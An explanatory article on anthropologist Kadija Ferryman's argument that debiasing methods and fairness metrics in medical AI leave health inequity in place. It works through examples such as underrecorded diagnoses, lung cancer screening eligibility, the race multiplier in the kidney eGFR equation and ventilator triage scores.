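# Kadija Ferryman on why technical fairness fixes are not enough in health AI

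## Who is Kadija Ferryman, and which technical fixes does she question?

Kadija Ferryman is an anthropologist at Johns Hopkins University who studies race, ethics and policy in health technology. She argues that engineers can make a medical AI model treat groups of patients more equally, by whatever measure they choose, and still leave in place health inequity, meaning unjust and avoidable differences in health or care between groups. She reasons that medical data come from a health system with a history of unequal treatment, and the model is then used in that same system.

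Hospitals and health agencies use AI to predict costs and missed appointments and to help diagnose diseases from diabetes to lung cancer. Some of these tools work better for some people than for others. *Rooting Out AI’s Biases*, a 2023 feature on Ferryman and her colleagues in the magazine *Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health*, mentions chest X-ray software that did worse for Black patients and skin cancer detectors that were less accurate on darker skin. Computer scientists have responded with debiasing and fairness metrics. Debiasing changes a model's data, training or output so that it treats groups more equally by some measure. Fairness metrics are numbers that compare a model's performance or decisions across groups. Ferryman questions the idea that these technical fixes are enough.

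### From genomics to health algorithms

Ferryman studied anthropology at Yale and earned a doctorate in it at the New School for Social Research, according to *Kadija Ferryman*, a profile by Data & Society, the research institute where she later worked. She also did policy research on racial discrimination and public housing redevelopment at the Urban Institute in Washington, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Kadija Ferryman*. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence through a Cultural Anthropology Lens*, an episode of their podcast *Bioethics in the Margins*, Johnson and Barwise trace her interest to an early curiosity about how different cultures define illness. One of her examples in the episode is the sequencing of the human genome, from which different scientific communities drew very different conclusions.

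Ferryman's doctoral research, in the early 2010s, dealt with the ethics of using genomics to diagnose disease. At the time, the federal government was paying health care providers to adopt electronic health records (EHRs), digital records of patients' care that in the United States are shaped largely by billing. Researchers hoped these records would make up for the lack of diversity in clinical trials, where 86% of participants were white as late as 2014. Ferryman doubted it, according to Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health. The records leave out people who can't get care, and people who do get it may get worse care. For example, emergency departments give painkillers for broken bones to 74% of white patients and 57% of Black patients. Pooling such records adds more Black patients to the data, but the data still reflect their undertreatment.

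As a postdoctoral researcher at Data & Society in New York, she led a study of bias in precision medicine with the technology scholar danah boyd as co-investigator, according to the Center for the Study of Social Difference's *Kadija Ferryman* (2023), which describes a talk she gave in November 2017. She recalls that people in health care accepted that algorithms could be biased in criminal justice, but told her that "it's different in health care" because everyone there was trying to help. She then moved to New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. As Apple, Google and Amazon moved into medicine, she remarked in NYU Tandon's *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* that some health systems were neglecting basic quality of care. She is now core faculty at the Johns Hopkins Berman Institute of Bioethics and an assistant professor of health policy and management.

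Her main texts and talks on the subject are these:

- Ferryman and Pitcan (2018), in *Fairness in Precision Medicine*, reported the Data & Society study, for which they interviewed 21 people.
- The Cancer Letter's *Artificial intelligence can entrench disparities* (2018) is an editorial she wrote with Robert Winn of the University of Illinois Cancer Center.
- Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, reviewed the ethical problems at each step of building a medical model. Ferryman is the fifth of six authors.
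- Ferryman (2022), in *Framing Inequity in Health Technology*, writing alone, proposed racialization, the creation and maintenance of racial hierarchies, as a frame to set beside "data bias".
- Ferryman (2022), in *Rethinking the AI Chasm*, again alone, contributed a commentary to the *American Journal of Bioethics*.
- The University of Oslo's *Health data as political artifacts* is a short undated essay, also hers alone.
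- Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi (2023), in *Considering Biased Data as Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Health Care*, brought the argument to doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.
- AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, from a radiology news site, covers her June 2024 keynote to the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine.

She co-wrote about half of these, so the 2022 review and the Oslo essay are the safest guides to her own views.

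### What the fixes do

A model might use patients' records to flag people at high risk of a disease. Developers train it on past patients, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match what clinicians recorded as closely as possible. If the model is then worse at spotting the disease in one group, the developers have several options.

They can collect more data from that group. Chen and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney injury whose developers had data from 703,782 patients, but women made up only 6.38% of the training data, and the model did worse for women. The natural remedy would be to add more women's records. Another option is to train first on a balanced dataset and then on the lopsided one, but other work cited in the review found that this doesn't simply fix the problem. Developers often aim for representative data, in which groups appear in proportion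 to their share of the population, but this is less helpful for a small group, which stays small in a representative sample. It is also hard to collect data from people who never go to the hospital, as the Johns Hopkins biostatistician Elizabeth Chin points out in the magazine feature.

When a group has too few patient records, developers can add synthetic ones. They fit a statistical model to the real records and use it to generate as many similar records as they need. Imputation is a smaller change, in which software fills a blank in a real record with a value estimated from similar patients. Both techniques rely on existing records, so if doctors have been missing a disease in some group, the synthetic records will tend to lack the diagnosis too.

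A third option is to remove race as an input. Some clinical scores include a race correction, an adjustment for the patient's recorded race. One such score estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier cesarean. It gives Black and Hispanic women a lower chance, though Chen and colleagues note that researchers don't understand the cause of the underlying association well. Deleting the race term is easy, but the other inputs may still reflect how the health system treated people of different races. *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026) concludes that simple removal is insufficient for this sort of reason. Ferryman doesn't treat removal as the obviously right answer either. In slides on lung function tests in *Mitigating Racial and Ethnic Bias in Clinical Algorithms*, Ferryman lists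 ethical factors to weigh whether one keeps the correction or drops it. Developers can also drop race from a model while keeping it in the records. Canada and France don't record race and ethnicity in their national health databases, so nobody can use those databases to check for racial disparities.

Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training without changing the records themselves. Normally every patient contributes equally to the total error that training tries to reduce, so a model can score well by getting the majority right. In the kidney dataset, a developer who wanted women and men to carry equal total weight would count each woman's record about 14.7 times as heavily as each man's (93.62 divided by 6.38). But the model then depends heavily on a small number of women, and may learn patterns that don't hold for other women. A related method minimizes the error for whichever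 group the model serves worst, instead of the average error.

Lastly, developers can write fairness into the goal of training. With a penalty, the model minimizes

prediction error + λ × (gap between groups),

where λ is a number the developer picks: the larger it is, the more accuracy the model will give up to close the gap. A constraint does the same job by forbidding any gap above a set limit. The best result that Chen and colleagues report comes from this family. The American system for paying health insurance plans undercompensates insurers for members with certain conditions, including mental illness and substance use disorders, which gives insurers a reason to keep such people out. Researchers who added constraints or penalties to the payment formula removed nearly all of the undercompensation for one group, with a negligible loss of overall fit. When later work built several groups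 into the formula, most of the groups left out of it gained as well. So these methods can do real good, at least where the harm consists of a wrong number in a formula.

### What the metrics measure

"Gap between groups" needs a definition, and there are many on offer. Group fairness is the requirement that a chosen performance measure be about equal across predefined groups. A common choice of measure is the true positive rate, the share of sick people whom the model flags:

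P(flagged | sick, group A) = P(flagged | sick, group B)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the probability that the model flags a person from group A who is in fact sick.

Suppose each group contains 100 sick people, and the model flags 80 of them in group A and 60 in group B. The developer could lower the threshold for flagging people in B until the model catches 80 there too, which would cause more false alarms, or raise the threshold in A until the model catches only 60. Both changes satisfy the equation, but the second leaves 20 more sick people unflagged and makes nobody better off. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher whom Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health interviewed, worries about this "leveling down" because the easiest way to equalize accuracy tends to involve it. In the same article, Ferryman makes the milder point that adjusting a model for fairness can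 lower its overall accuracy, and that improving it for one group can make it worse for others. She doesn't much like the alternative of building a separate model for each group, since someone would then have to decide which one to use for a patient who is both Black and Latino.

The other standard measure is calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the patients it rates at 20% risk have the disease. Developers can check this for each group separately.

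Developers compute both measures from recorded outcomes, a weakness that matters a great deal for Ferryman's argument. In the equation, "sick" means "recorded as sick", and the record might be a diagnosis code, a phrase in a doctor's notes or a bill. Chen and colleagues point out that providers use diagnosis codes for billing and have incentives to report too little or too much. They add that women can show different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome and get delayed care, which can skew the diagnoses in the notes.

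Ferryman gives the example of multiple sclerosis, which doctors tend to underdiagnose in minority patients. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people in group B have the disease and doctors have diagnosed 60 of them. A model trained on those records flags 48 of the 60 and none of the other 40, so its true positive rate according to the records is 80%. If the rate in group A is also 80%, and doctors there have missed nobody, the model passes a test for equal true positive rates. Yet it finds 80% of the people who have the disease in group A and only 48% in group B. A calibration check would also miss the problem, because the model's low risk estimates for group B will match the low number of recorded diagnoses. The objection is much weaker for outcomes that clinicians rarely miss, such as deaths in hospital, although one could still ask whether worse care caused some of those deaths.

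### Two meanings of bias

People disagree about whether a model has been "debiased" partly because they mean different things by "bias". Ferryman and Pitcan observed in 2018 that the definition varies among the fields that meet in precision medicine. In computer science, bias is a property of a dataset or of the model built on it, for example when the sample leaves people out or the labels are wrong. In medicine and social science, it is a tendency that gets in the way of unprejudiced judgment, or that advances prejudice for or against a group. Both definitions involve an error that favors one group over another, but computer scientists look for it in the data, while researchers in medicine and social science look for it in the result.

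An engineer who has balanced the sample and cleaned up the labels can therefore correctly say that the bias is gone, even though a doctor sees the same tool putting patients at a disadvantage. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dispelling Disparities*, Ferryman describes an algorithm that used accurate data but still rated Black patients as needing fewer resources than white patients who were, on average, less sick. American health care spends less on Black patients, and the algorithm had learned that pattern.

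Ferryman and Pitcan deliberately left the word "bias" vague in their interviews so that people could use it as they saw fit. Their own working definition covers human assumptions, automation and the handling of data. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, from 2025, also uses the term broadly, applying "AI bias" to every stage from data collection to the use of the algorithm. In the University of Oslo essay, written after the interviews, Ferryman wants to stop talking about biased datasets altogether and to treat health data as artifacts of the society that made them.

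### Enough, or worth doing?

Ferryman does not oppose debiasing. In the Oslo essay she calls representative datasets "a good starting place", but says that they, and the removal of race variables, "may not be enough". According to AuntMinnie, she told the imaging specialists in 2024 that she and her co-authors "don't say that we shouldn't try to impute data" or build better datasets. For multiple sclerosis, she proposes a technical adjustment of her own, setting the model to produce more false positives, because she considers an unnecessary follow-up better than a missed diagnosis. She would then have developers test the model on as diverse a group as possible and review it periodically once it is in use to see whether it is narrowing or widening disparities.

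Ferryman thinks the gaps that fairness metrics find can still be useful. In Discover's *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data*, she suggests that if an algorithm is less accurate for women and for people with public insurance, this is a sign that they aren't getting equal care, and a hospital could start investigating there.

Ferryman comes closest to rejecting the technology in her 2018 Cancer Letter editorial with Winn. They call for better data and more diverse engineering teams, but also ask whether some of these tools "should be developed at all", since low-tech interventions may work as well and be a better use of the money.

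## Why might more representative data leave health inequity in place?

Ferryman once watched an online talk about a machine learning tool for detecting prostate cancer. The speaker didn't mention health disparities, so Ferryman asked afterwards how the team had considered them. She knew the subject partly because several of her relatives have the disease. She was told that the team had used a representative dataset.

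In her University of Oslo essay, Ferryman argues that including a proportional share of Black men in a dataset isn't enough, because "it also matters how they are represented in that data". Black men are more likely than white men to get prostate cancer and to die of it. They are also less likely to have a diagnostic MRI scan or to get treatment that follows the guidelines, and they wait longer between diagnosis and treatment. Biology may account for part of the difference in outcomes, but there is evidence that Black and white men who receive similar care do similarly well. A dataset with a proportional share of Black men therefore still describes men who, on average, got worse care than white men.

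Suppose developers use such records to predict how long men survive after a prostate cancer diagnosis. If Black men in the records died sooner partly because they waited longer for treatment, the model will tend to predict shorter survival for Black men. Adding more records would make the estimate more precise by reducing random error, but the waiting times would affect it just as much as before.

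### The 2017 interviews

Ferryman had collected examples of how this happens in an earlier study with Mikaela Pitcan, a researcher at Data & Society. Between May and September 2017, they interviewed 21 people for 45 to 90 minutes each. They recruited biomedical researchers, bioethicists, technologists and patient advocates by snowball sampling, starting with their own professional networks and following the contacts outward.

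Ferryman and Pitcan acknowledge the limits of their method. Only two interviewees were patient advocates. The interviewers aimed for a few people in each category rather than continuing until they stopped hearing new themes. The All of Us Research Program, a federal project to collect health data from a million volunteers, was in the news at the time, so interviewees probably talked about it more than they otherwise would have. Above all, the interviewees were describing perceived risks, and Ferryman and Pitcan warn against treating those concerns as findings of actual harm. The study is therefore a good guide to how health data can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

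Many of the interviewees' worries were about electronic health records. Hospitals designed these records for billing, and several interviewees feared that researchers would mistake billing data for clinical data. Clinicians often fill in the record after treating the patient. According to work by Kathleen Pine and Melissa Mazmanian that Ferryman and Pitcan cite, they then fit the sequence of events to the software's options, which must translate into billing codes, so even a complete record can differ from what happened.

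Even an honest, careful entry may not mean the same thing in two hospitals. Jake Marcus, a software engineer who built predictive models from health data, said that death is a clear label, but that doctors define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in different ways. His team worked out its definitions with doctors, and he acknowledged that another team might have chosen different ones. He had also found that hospitals differ in what they count as the time of admission. Sabrina Suckiel, a genetic counselor, described a similar problem with genetic tests, where one company may call a variant probably harmful while another says its significance is unknown.

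Developers often make a dataset more diverse by pooling records from many hospitals. If hospitals that serve different populations also define sepsis differently, sepsis rates can appear to differ between those populations even when they don't.

Some people and facts also never reach the record. MIT Technology Review's *The high-tech medicine of the future may be biased*, a news report on the study, named the uninsured first among those who stand to lose from precision medicine for this reason. Lisa Parker, a bioethicist at the University of Pittsburgh, told the interviewers that the old problem of access to care would "continue to plague us for some time". Patients with good access can have gaps in their records too. Christy Collins, one of the two patient advocates, said that some features that identify her daughter's rare syndrome wouldn't appear in the girl's medical record because they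 aren't medical problems in themselves. American patients who go to several institutions leave parts of their history in systems that often can't exchange data. The biomedical researcher Stefan Zajic contrasted this with Britain, where a genomics project could link the DNA sequences of 100,000 people to decades of their health service records.

James Faghmous, a computer scientist among the interviewees, thought that some technologists were too far from the data to notice such things. He called this a "lack of data empathy", a phrase Ferryman and Pitcan took up. Data empathy means knowing how, why and where the data were collected. An analyst who has it would ask who decided that a patient had sepsis, and by what definition, before training a model to predict sepsis.

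Some interviewees also doubted that a dataset with the right percentages would be usefully representative. Paul Glimcher of New York University, which was planning its own large health study, cited Project Baseline, a study run by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Baseline was recruiting in Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley. Glimcher argued that it could meet its target for African American participants there and still reveal little about African Americans elsewhere. Baseline's team replied that they were also recruiting in Los Angeles, North Carolina and the wider Bay Area, and that they knew their sample wouldn't be perfect. Parker worried that volunteers of any race are likely to be unusually interested in health and technology.

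These are all problems with what goes into the data. In a talk that November, according to the Center for the Study of Social Difference, Ferryman called them "embedded biases" and distinguished them from "biases in outcome", which can arise even when the data are sound. Parker gave an extreme example. A government might learn which people have a high risk of asthma from air pollution, then use their dependence on public housing money to keep them out of cities, supposedly for their own good. She acknowledged that this might not be realistic, but a better dataset would not prevent it.

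### How a screening rule shaped the lung cancer records

Karriem Watson, who specialized in recruiting minority and underserved people for clinical research, gave the most detailed case in the study. It begins with the National Lung Screening Trial, which enrolled about 53,000 people and became the basis for American guidelines on lung cancer screening. Watson said that only 4% of participants were African American, or roughly 2,100 people.

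Watson gave the resulting rule as age 55 to 80 and "30 packs per year of smoking". He misstated the unit, and Ferryman and Pitcan left the slip uncorrected. The rule uses pack-years:

pack-years = packs smoked per day × years of smoking

Thirty pack-years is a pack a day for 30 years, or two packs a day for 15. Thirty packs a year would be fewer than two cigarettes a day, which almost any regular smoker exceeds. Watson then talked about people who don't smoke a pack a day, so he probably meant 30 pack-years.

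At the time of the interview, the US Preventive Services Task Force, the expert panel behind the guideline, recommended yearly scans for people aged 55 to 80 with at least 30 pack-years who still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. Someone who had smoked half a pack a day for 40 years had 20 pack-years and didn't qualify. Watson said the rule excluded most of the people he saw when he took screening into the community. He attributed their lighter smoking to menthol cigarettes. The study has no data on that explanation, but his argument holds without it if many Black smokers develop lung cancer before reaching 30 pack-years. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on later research, confirms the general pattern that Black people are less likely to be eligible for screening even though they are more likely to develop lung cancer and die from it.

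If fewer Black smokers qualify for screening, fewer get scans, and doctors miss the chance to find their tumors early. Ferryman adds the link to late diagnosis, which the 2018 study doesn't mention. In the Oslo essay, she says the higher share of Black patients with advanced lung cancer in clinical data is "likely connected" to the lack of early screening. The hedge is appropriate because eligibility isn't the only obstacle. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Artificial intelligence may close the gap in lung cancer control* reports lower screening rates among high-risk Black patients and attributes worse outcomes to unequal access to screening.

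People who miss screening have no scan in their records, and Ferryman and Pitcan warn that researchers may later use those records to study lung cancer. A developer could assemble a dataset that includes Black patients in the right proportion, and a model trained on it would still learn that their cancers tend to be advanced at diagnosis. The dataset would not show that a screening rule was partly responsible.

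This case partly supports the call for representative data, since the trouble started with a trial that had too few Black participants. But the trial admitted only people with at least 30 pack-years. Even if its organizers had enrolled three times as many Black smokers under that condition, they would have learned nothing about whether screening helps people who smoke less. They would have had to change the entry criteria as well as the number of participants from each group.

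In 2021 the Task Force lowered the starting age to 50 and the threshold to 20 pack-years, so the person who smoked half a pack a day for 40 years now qualifies. Someone who smoked eight cigarettes a day for 40 years has 16 pack-years and still doesn't qualify. In 2023 the American Cancer Society also dropped the limit on years since quitting from its own guideline. But developers who train models on older records will still be using data from patients whom doctors screened under the old rule.

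UCSF discusses research on whether AI models that predict a person's risk could replace fixed cutoffs and reduce the racial gap in eligibility. Such a model could help people the present rule excludes, but not if it estimates risk from the CT scan itself, because they don't get the scan.

### When equal rates hide unequal detection

The multiple sclerosis example showed that a model can pass a group fairness test while missing more sick people in one group. The next question is what happens when developers respond by collecting more data. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from Ferryman.

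Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people with the same disease. Doctors have recorded the disease in 80 people in group A and 50 in group B. A model flags 80% of the recorded cases in each group and none of the unrecorded ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded as sick | 80 | 50 |
| Flagged by the model | 64 | 40 |
| Measured true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
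| Share of all sick people found | 64% | 40% |

The groups are the same size and the measured rates are equal, so the developers could reasonably report that the data are representative and the model is fair. Yet the model finds 64 sick people in one group and 40 in the other. When a model flags only recorded cases,

share of sick people found = measured true positive rate × share of sick people recorded.

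This is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for group A and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for group B. The whole gap comes from the second factor, which the fairness metric does not include.

Now suppose the developers double the data from group B. The data now include 200 sick people, of whom doctors have recorded 100, and the model flags 80. It still finds 40% of the sick people. More data might make the model better at recognizing recorded cases, but even if it flagged all of them, it would find only 50% of the sick people in group B, which is less than it already finds in group A.

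The assumption that the model flags no unrecorded cases is pessimistic. A real model would probably flag some, since undiagnosed patients can have much the same symptoms and test results as diagnosed ones. But the developers would count these as false alarms, because the records list the patients as healthy. If they adjusted the model to reduce false alarms, they might remove some of its most useful warnings.

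Unrecorded disease is common enough to matter. According to Discover, an estimated 170,000 Americans a year have heart attacks without noticeable symptoms. If no doctor diagnoses the attack, it doesn't enter the record.

One promising technical response is an algorithm, described in the University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data*, that corrects for sick people being recorded as healthy because nobody tested them. To test it, the researchers relabeled some sick patients in simulated data as untested and healthy. A standard model trained on the altered data did worse than chance at telling patients with sepsis from those without. With the correction, the model was right about 60% of the time, as good as a model trained on data in which everyone had an equal chance of being tested.

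So engineers can sometimes correct for missing diagnoses without waiting for the health system to change, and the problem is not entirely beyond technical methods. But the Michigan researchers knew what the bias was because they had created it. A developer working with real hospital records would first need some idea of which patients went untested, which takes the kind of knowledge Faghmous was asking for.

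### Biased data as artifacts

In the Oslo essay, Ferryman calls health data "political artifacts". In medical imaging, an artifact is an unwanted feature, such as a streak on a scan, that doesn't correspond to anything in the patient's body. Ferryman uses the word more as an archaeologist would, for an object that can teach us about the people who made it. Health data are political artifacts in her sense because they carry traces of who holds power in a society and also affect how that power works. The lung cancer records fit both parts of this description because a screening rule affected them and they may influence the next rule.

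This is also why she wants to drop the phrase "biased datasets". She quotes the writer Kinjal Dave, who worries that talk of bias draws attention to the intentions of individual technologists and away from the power of the institutions they work for. Ferryman advises analysts to investigate what kinds of marginalization their data might represent, and AI teams to bring in anthropologists, sociologists and historians to help.

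She developed the idea in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2023 with Maxine Mackintosh of Genomics England and the Alan Turing Institute, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT. The three challenge the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", which implies that bad data should be cleaned up or thrown away. They want developers to find out first why the data look as they do.

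AuntMinnie's report on Ferryman's 2024 keynote explains how this would work. If data are missing for some group, a purely technical team might impute the missing values, collect more records, or remove the group from the dataset. Under the artifact approach, the developers would bring together people from several disciplines to ask why the data are missing and whether some groups are undertreated or excluded more than others. If the data contain a race correction, they would ask why someone introduced it and how clinicians use it. The developers would then use the answers to revise the model's assumptions or the problem it is meant to solve. With the lung cancer records, for instance, they might switch from predicting who has advanced cancer to predicting who would benefit from a scan that the current rule denies them.

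Ghassemi gives similar advice in *How an archaeological approach can help leverage biased data in AI* (Ouyang, 2023), published by MIT. She recommends involving a bioethicist or a suitably trained clinician while the team is still formulating the problem, because computer scientists often don't know the history behind their data. She also recalls that the three authors, in their discussions, had compared data to a cracked mirror, whose reflection may be neither accurate nor flattering. Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University, who wasn't one of the authors, adds that a lung cancer dataset from a hospital in Uganda may have different biases from an American one. If so, a team can't do this research once and apply it everywhere. Shared documentation would help, and Gameiro, Woite and colleagues (2025) have started a community repository for it in *The Data Artifacts Glossary*.

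Ouyang calls the journal article an opinion piece, and it is best read as a proposal for how to work. More unusually, it suggests that biased data can be useful. Ferryman and Pitcan had noted in 2018 that health researchers were analyzing data to find bias in end-of-life care, and that algorithms might reveal such patterns across whole institutions.

A study of arthritic knees that Discover describes alongside Ferryman's remarks shows what this can achieve. Black and low-income patients often reported much more knee pain than white patients, but doctors were less likely to recommend them for surgery and tended to attribute the extra pain to stress or other psychological causes. The researchers trained a model on knee X-rays and patients' own reports of pain instead of radiologists' diagnoses. It predicted who was in pain better than the doctors did. The X-rays contained physical signs that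 radiologists had overlooked, probably because medical knowledge of arthritis comes almost entirely from research on white patients. The crucial step, changing what the model learned to predict, was technical, but someone first had to doubt the radiologists' labels.

Ferryman's suggestion that hospitals treat uneven accuracy as a sign of unequal care is harder to apply. A model can be less accurate for a group because the group gets worse care, because the dataset includes too few of its members, or because the disease looks different in them. The hospital would have to investigate to know which. The method can also miss unequal care. In the illustration above, both measured rates are 80%, so a hospital looking for a gap would find none and might conclude that care was equal. To find the missing cases, it would need information from outside the records, such as tests of a random sample of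 people from each group.

It would also need data on who belongs to which group. In a letter to the journal that November, *Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Care*, Azizi, Vedelli and Anand (2023) stressed that data on race and ethnicity are missing throughout the health care system, particularly for underserved populations, and warned that AI tools trained on data with these gaps are likely to widen health inequities. The gaps also limit the artifact approach, because historians and anthropologists can ask why nobody recorded patients' race but can't use those records to compare how doctors treated Black and white patients.

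## What do clinical practice and deployment add that a fairness metric misses?

Even if a hospital recorded every patient's race correctly, someone would still have to decide how its software should use it. Doctors and researchers have often built race into the formula. Ferryman's 2022 review for the Social Science Research Council compares three ways of framing inequity in health technology and uses these race corrections as a main example.

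### Digital divide, data bias and racialization

The digital divide is the gap between groups in their access to information technology and their use of it. African Americans, for example, are less likely than other groups to register for online access to their medical records. Broadband would improve access, and Xavier Becerra, then the US health secretary, presented it as a way to reduce health disparities. Ferryman agrees that broadband would help. But she cites research in which some African American and Latino patients were open to online portals yet feared losing their personal relationship with their doctors, a concern that faster internet wouldn't address.

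People who treat unfairness as data bias look for what a dataset leaves out and what its users misunderstand about it. In one case, Black patients were told they carried a genetic marker for a heart condition and had unnecessary follow-up tests. Researchers had misclassified the marker because their studies included too few Black people. More diverse data would probably have prevented this. Ferryman objects that such remedies address only the data, so people keep repairing individual datasets without asking why the same groups are repeatedly disadvantaged.

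In her third frame, racialization, Ferryman starts from racial hierarchies and examines how they enter medicine. She cites Julie Netherland and Helena Hansen's work on opioids, which shows that Americans tend to treat Black users as criminals and white users as patients. A dataset that listed arrests for one group and prescriptions for the other could be accurate in every entry and still reflect that unequal treatment. Ferryman wants developers to look into the history behind the data and to ask whom the tool might harm and whose expertise went into it. She offers the frame as a complement to the other two.

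### The race multiplier in the kidney equation

Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. When they fail, creatinine builds up, so doctors use its level, with age and sex, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means worse kidney function.

An equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The rationale was that Black people supposedly have more muscle, so that a high creatinine level would be less of a warning sign in them. Ferryman says that corrections like this one have limited or questionable research behind them and draw on racial stereotypes. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the 2009 equation is

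eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black,

and the equation that replaced it in 2021 is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

The old equation gives a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 an eGFR of 18.6 if he is white and 21.5 if he is Black. American patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20, so only the white man could start, even though both men have the same blood test result. The new equation gives 19.7 for both.

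To make the new equation, researchers removed the race multiplier and refitted the other numbers. It gives lower estimates for Black patients and slightly higher ones for everyone else. A white man of 50 whose old estimate was 19.5 now gets 20.7 and has to wait a little longer.

The change has helped some patients a great deal. In 2022 the national transplant network required race-neutral estimates for new registrations, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Transplant centers also had to correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* counted 274 Black patients at one center who were eligible for a correction. Of these, 109 were credited with an average of 2.7 more years of waiting time. Another 104 received no credit because they didn't have the required laboratory records, and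 the rest had died, left the list or already received a transplant. Patients who received no credit were more likely to have blood tests only from dialysis, which people start when their kidneys are already failing. So the new equation did little for people whose earlier decline had gone undocumented, which is the sort of obstacle Ferryman has in mind.

The equation matters less for other decisions. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* looked at diabetes drugs in 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones, and found that the change had a minimal effect on doses and eligibility.

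The old equation has also been used outside hospitals. In a white paper on health algorithms, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) cites reports that federal courts were still using it to decide whether to release prisoners early for ill health. Its multiplier makes a Black prisoner's kidneys look healthier, which weakens his case for release.

### Why removing race may not be enough

Developers may not be able to avoid the harms of race corrections by leaving race out. Ferryman's example is New Jersey's guidelines for rationing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, a case she takes from work by Harald Schmidt, Dorothy Roberts and Nwamaka Eneanya. The guidelines didn't use race. They ranked patients partly by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that gives up to 4 points for each of six organ systems. Patients with fewer points had higher priority because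 they were more likely to survive.

SOFA uses creatinine to score the kidneys. The man with a creatinine level of 3.6 would get 3 points for his kidneys even if he had been at that level for years and the virus hadn't damaged them. Black Americans have higher rates of kidney disease and high blood pressure, which Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya attribute largely to structural racism and other social disadvantages. In their view, the score therefore unjustly moves Black patients down the list.

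Two hospital studies support part of this. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients were more likely to have a score of 6 or above on their first day, even after the researchers controlled for advanced kidney disease and other conditions, so chronic illness can't fully explain the difference. In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Black patients again had higher scores, but hospital deaths did not differ significantly between Black and white patients. If the score makes Black patients look less likely to survive than they are, a hospital that follows it will wrongly give them lower priority for care.

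Developers could catch that error with a fairness metric by comparing predicted with actual deaths in each group, since death is a label they can trust. The harder objection is that even a perfectly calibrated score would give Black patients fewer ventilators if they really are less likely to survive because of illnesses caused by worse living conditions. People would then have to decide whether saving the most lives justifies that result.

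Black patients might not lose out, though. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients. When the pool included people with and without COVID-19, the rules that ranked patients favored Black and Hispanic patients over white ones. Ranking by age gave a ventilator to 59.8% of Black patients and 46.6% of white patients. Earlier simulations with only COVID-19 patients had the opposite result. A rule's effect seems to depend heavily on which patients are in the hospital at the time.

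Including race also has technical risks. Vinith Suriyakumar, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Berk Ustun have shown that giving a model information about patients' groups can make its predictions worse for some of those groups. This can happen when a model makes the same adjustment for every member of a group. An adjustment that suits older Black patients may be wrong for younger ones, and if most of the Black patients in the data are older, the average for Black patients won't show the error.

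I don't expect a general rule to settle whether race belongs in a model. Developers have to build the model with and without race, compare the two versions for each group, and know what doctors will do with the result. The harm in the transplant case came from making Black patients look healthier, while in the ventilator case it comes from making them look sicker.

### "A kind of Whac-A-Mole"

New Jersey could have dropped creatinine from its score. Ferryman considers this option, but points out that medicine has many race corrections and that developers copy them into other products, such as phone apps that estimate disease risk. Rooting out bias becomes "a kind of Whac-A-Mole", because after people fix one tool, another biased one appears. Correcting the kidney equation alone required a national task force, a new formula, a mandate from the transplant network and a search through old laboratory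 records.

This is a good reason to examine where the corrections come from, but a weaker reason not to fix them one at a time, since patients at that single transplant center gained a combined 298.5 years of waiting time.

Racialization helps a developer more with finding problems than with choosing solutions. Someone who knew the history of claims about Black bodies would have been suspicious of the muscle-mass rationale and asked for the evidence. In the ventilator case, racialization helps explain why creatinine is higher in some groups, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to remove creatinine. Removing creatinine would also discard information about kidneys that the virus had just damaged. To decide, the developer would still need the kinds of simulations and metrics that Ferryman finds insufficient.

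### What happens after the prediction

A fairness metric usually measures a model's output, but patients benefit only if that output leads to useful action. The biases in outcome that Ferryman and Pitcan described in their 2018 interview study arise at this later stage. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 sick people in each of two groups. If 90% of those flagged in one group get treatment and 60% in the other, 72 people get treatment in the first group and 48 in the second, even though the model flagged both groups at the same rate.

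Some of the interviewees' worries were about patients who can't make use of a prediction. Bradford Hesse of the National Cancer Institute feared that people who struggle with numbers would misunderstand their risks and make bad decisions. Better explanations might help these people, but not patients in areas with few doctors, whom Ferryman and Pitcan also expected to fall behind. A later study by Ferryman and Kane, *Perspectives on healthcare artificial intelligence policy from health equity professionals* (2026), reports a related concern about hospitals, which may be able to buy an AI tool but struggle to pay for its upkeep.

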